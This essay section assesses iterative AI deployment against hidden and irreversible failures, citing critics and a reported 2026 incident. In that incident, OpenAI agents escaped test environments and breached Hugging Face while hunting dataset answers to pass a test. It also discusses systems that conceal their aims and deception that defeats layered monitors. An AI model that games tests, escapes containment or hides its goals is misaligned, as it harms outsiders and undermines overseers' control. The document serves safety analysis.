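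## Does the argument hold when a failure is hidden or cannot be undone?

The overhang argument holds that people should meet each new ability early, while their mistakes with it are still small. But early mistakes help only if people notice them and can recover from them. A developer can learn from a failure after release under four conditions:

1. The failure is visible, so someone notices it and traces it to the model.
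2. The damage is limited, so other people can bear it and the developer gets another try.
3. The failure is reversible, so the developer can withdraw or repair the model and people can put right most of the damage.
4. The failure is informative about the next system, because the same cause would operate in a stronger model.

OpenAI's premise that progress is continuous supports only the last condition. If a failure is invisible or uninformative, the developer learns nothing from release, so *l*, the learning term in the earlier calculation, is zero. If the damage is vast or permanent, the developer may learn a great deal, but too late to use it.

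### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Visible? | Limited? | Reversible? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse of a hosted model | Partly, if the developer looks | Usually | Access yes, harm to victims often not | Yes, until attackers change methods |
| Harmful chatbot update | Often within days | Usually | The model yes, some effects on users not | Yes |
| Agents acting on outside systems | Sometimes late | Depends on what they can reach | Often only in part | Partly |
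| Capable system that conceals its aims | No | Not necessarily | Perhaps not | No, and possibly misleading |

OpenAI's argument fits ordinary misuse fairly well. A developer can find suspicious accounts, close them and use what it saw to improve its classifiers. But it can't undo the theft of records, and the argument fits only when attackers have modest aims. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, the harm would far outweigh anything the developer learned. So a developer can reasonably leave much minor misuse to investigators after release, but it has to test for the worst kinds beforehand.

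The argument works best for a harmful chatbot update, because a fault like GPT-4o's flattery soon brings complaints and the developer can restore the old version. But if a chatbot slowly nudged its users' political opinions in one direction, they might not complain, and the developer could miss the fault for years.

Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done to outside systems. It may have sent messages, deleted files or changed settings on other people's computers, and those people may notice before the developer does. How far the damage spreads depends partly on how well they have secured their systems, which the developer can't check in advance.

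The hardest case is a capable system that has aims its developer did not intend and behaves well whenever it might be under observation. Here a quiet period after release is poor evidence of safety. Suppose the developer starts with a probability p that the model has a serious fault, and that such a fault would stay out of sight for the whole period with probability q. After a period without incident, the probability of a fault is

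p × q / (p × q + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10% and the period is six months. If an ordinary fault has a 50% chance of being detected each month, q is about 1.6%, and the developer can lower its estimate to about 0.2%. If a concealing system has only a 1% chance of being detected each month, q is about 94%, and the estimate should fall only to 9.5%. A developer that assumes an ordinary fault when the system is concealing one will underestimate the danger by a factor of about 55. These numbers are invented, but the developer will make the same kind of error whenever a fault is much harder to detect than the developer assumes.

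### Two criticisms of the 2025 text

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised much of OpenAI's 2025 post on safety and alignment but thought its assumption of continuity far too strong. He worried about "phase changes", points between models where the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He suggested that GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research tool Deep Research may each have been such a point, and he expects the more serious ones to come later. Alignment methods may well stop working just as their failures become more dangerous, because greater capability can cause both. Experience with one system would then teach the developer least about the next when the next could do the most harm.

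Mowshowitz made a related point about OpenAI's reliance on several layers of protection. Suppose four layers each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, one action in 10,000 gets past all four. But a model skilled enough to deceive its safety tests may also be able to get round the monitors and investigators, and if the same skill defeats every layer, one action in ten gets through. Mowshowitz thinks a developer should count the extra layers as at most one more chance to catch a dangerous action.

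He nevertheless supports iterative deployment "at the current margins", with proper precautions, as long as developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He believes OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, and that safety reasons happen to favor the same choice for now. He finds it strange to respond to great uncertainty about a system's safety by deploying it, especially if the developer can't undo the deployment or the system might prevent the developer from undoing it. He would accept much bolder steps with closed models, because their developers have better options when something goes wrong.

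The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a harsher reply, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It represents its writer's views, not those of the whole institute. The response points out that forecasters normally call progress continuous when it follows the trend one would have drawn from past data. Such progress is predictable but can still be fast. OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's world is from the 1500s. A developer could foresee all of this and still have too little time to correct its mistakes. This seems the stronger criticism of continuity, because it holds even without a phase change.

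The writer's main argument is that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI had said that it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The writer answered that nobody has to run an experiment that may kill everyone in order to be scientific, since people can also reason from what they already know. For example, many species of large animals died out around the time that humans, who were more intelligent, arrived in their regions.

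That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did not rule out theory, since it wrote "just", and which also promised to act before risks fully develop. But the point about experiments still holds, because people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it.

The writer also objected to who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but admits that this is unproven. To try this plan, a developer must build AI that is close to being able to solve alignment, and nobody knows whether AI would become capable of causing a catastrophe before then. The writer concluded that the company should have to show that its system will not kill everyone. Brundage similarly complained that OpenAI was putting the burden on people who raise concerns.

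Developers can release today's weaker models while waiting to build superintelligence. These aims conflict if the releases bring superintelligence closer, or if developers treat a record of harmless releases as permission to build it. Waiting works only if rivals wait too, and the writer asked all the companies to stop racing.

OpenAI already conceded some of this in its 2025 text, which called earlier lessons "useful but not definitive" and allowed for restricted release. These caveats help with dangers that the developer suspects, but not much with a system that conceals its aims, since its good behaviour gives the developer no reason to restrict it.

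OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that this would be harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz had made a similar point about phase changes.

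Later in the year Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as preferring never to build superintelligence over losing control to it. With this proposal they accepted, in principle, the burden of proof that MIRI's writer wanted to place on them, although the standards would be shared and OpenAI's rivals would have to agree to them. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would not reveal a model's aims, but they also wanted the first threshold to prioritize whether people can still monitor what models do.

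### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Hidden failures also affect the value of safeguards. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai divided safety problems into two kinds. He called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so they are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy a system without a solution. Dai acknowledged that the difference is one of degree.

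If only the visible problems delay a release, then solving them sooner brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones before it. Suppose researchers need 12 months to solve a visible problem and 24 months to solve a hidden one, and the developer releases its system as soon as the visible one is solved. The hidden problem will be half solved at release. If a new technique solves the visible problem in six months, the hidden one will be only a quarter solved.

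This is worse than the earlier case of a developer with a fixed risk tolerance, because here the developer's estimate omits the hidden problem. The actual risk rises while the estimated risk stays the same.

Dai concluded that work on highly visible problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and may even be harmful. He thought it best to make hidden problems visible, which is almost as good as solving them because leaders would then wait. Once a problem becomes visible, further work on it may do harm as long as others remain hidden, so he thought researchers should be ready to move on.

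Dai's example of a problem that most AI companies can already see is AI helping terrorists build biological weapons. His examples of hidden problems, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), are more abstract. One is that advanced AI may make attack easier than defence. Another is that AI systems may be too weak at philosophy for people to rely on them in safety research. He admitted to some hopelessness about making all the problems on his list clear to the people who matter.

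Some readers doubted that leaders would delay a release even for problems they can see. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to deploy a system with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If so, solving visible problems makes the system safer without bringing its release forward. Dai replied that one could restate his argument to cover only problems that would hold up a release.

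The restated argument applies directly to safeguards that enable release, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 makes the argument more plausible than when Dai wrote. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults its staff could measure. But it released GPT-6 Astra despite signs that the model had become harder to monitor, so even a visible problem doesn't always prevent a release.

Another reader argued that many visible problems are worth solving even though leaving them unsolved would not delay dangerous AI. The reader's example was Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. If Carlsmith did not work on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, the document would be worse, but dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. The same reader thought that safety work is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate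 the problems in real models. By then the problems will probably be visible too, so Dai's advice would steer people away from them when the work is most useful. This is a good objection, although it assumes that the important problems will become visible in time.

Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can study a less visible one. Dai had anticipated this defence and answered that even more obscure problems may exist, which people could work on with less risk of hastening deployment.

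One commenter distrusted any argument against making an improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the commenter's reasoning would also excuse work on AI capabilities, which does harm partly through other people's decisions. The commenter worried more that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. If training removes only the faults that raters notice, the developer will find it harder to learn from the model, whether or not the model is released sooner.

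Dai's argument largely leaves out that release can also expose hidden problems. For example, OpenAI began to test systematically for emotional reliance on ChatGPT after many people had come to rely on it. A safeguard that permits release may therefore leave less time to work on hidden problems but also uncover some of them. However, it can uncover only problems that ordinary use brings out, and few of Dai's examples seem likely to appear in a chat log before it is too late to act.

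### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reported that several models were running with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, drove most of the activity. The break-in would have happened even if OpenAI had followed all its release rules, because those rules apply when a model goes out to customers, and this harm came from the kind of testing that helps a developer decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, but only at the Critical level.

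According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do. The incident is therefore weak evidence about a system with secret aims, but good evidence that a system can seriously harm outsiders while pursuing the goal its developer set.

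It also shows that a failure can be visible for a while before anyone learns from it. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer is supposed to learn from small early failures like these.

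Luck partly limited the damage, since the agents were looking for answers and not trying to cause harm. OpenAI could stop them, but it could not undo their entry into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. OpenAI first saw it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This matters for the next system because better barriers would contain a stronger model for a time but would not change how it approaches hard tasks.

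### Was the response iterative learning?

OpenAI afterwards cut its advanced training off from the live internet, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out to test whether the barriers hold. It also extended its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

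To test the changes, the company replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring in place, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. During the September escape that led to the 11-day pause, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

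The September case is better evidence than a replay, which shows only that the system would catch a failure its designers had already studied. Between May and July, OpenAI left warning signs unaddressed for weeks, whereas in September a person was looking at the problem within about 20 minutes. But a model had escaped again about ten weeks after the break-in, so OpenAI had become much better at noticing escapes than at preventing them.

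The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a further addition, a central service that can stop any research model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the service itself fails, it blocks requests to the models it covers until it recovers. A switch like this can limit the damage from a failure only after a person or monitor notices it.

This was iterative learning in the ordinary sense, as OpenAI found a cause, made repairs and did better the next time. But it gives little support to iterative deployment, because OpenAI didn't learn any of this from releasing a model. It also began with harm to another company, after OpenAI had passed up less harmful chances to learn.

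Outsiders can't fully judge how well OpenAI learned. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period contains many of the key events but leaves out the weeks when staff overlooked the earlier signs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report included almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning, and that the company wrongly saw the problem as mostly routine. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

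In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether the models, including some unreleased ones, could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Developers learn least about this kind of failure from ordinary use. If Apollo finds signs of it, OpenAI will have learned something important without a public release. How reassuring a clean result is will depend on how well Apollo's tests can catch a model that is trying to pass them.
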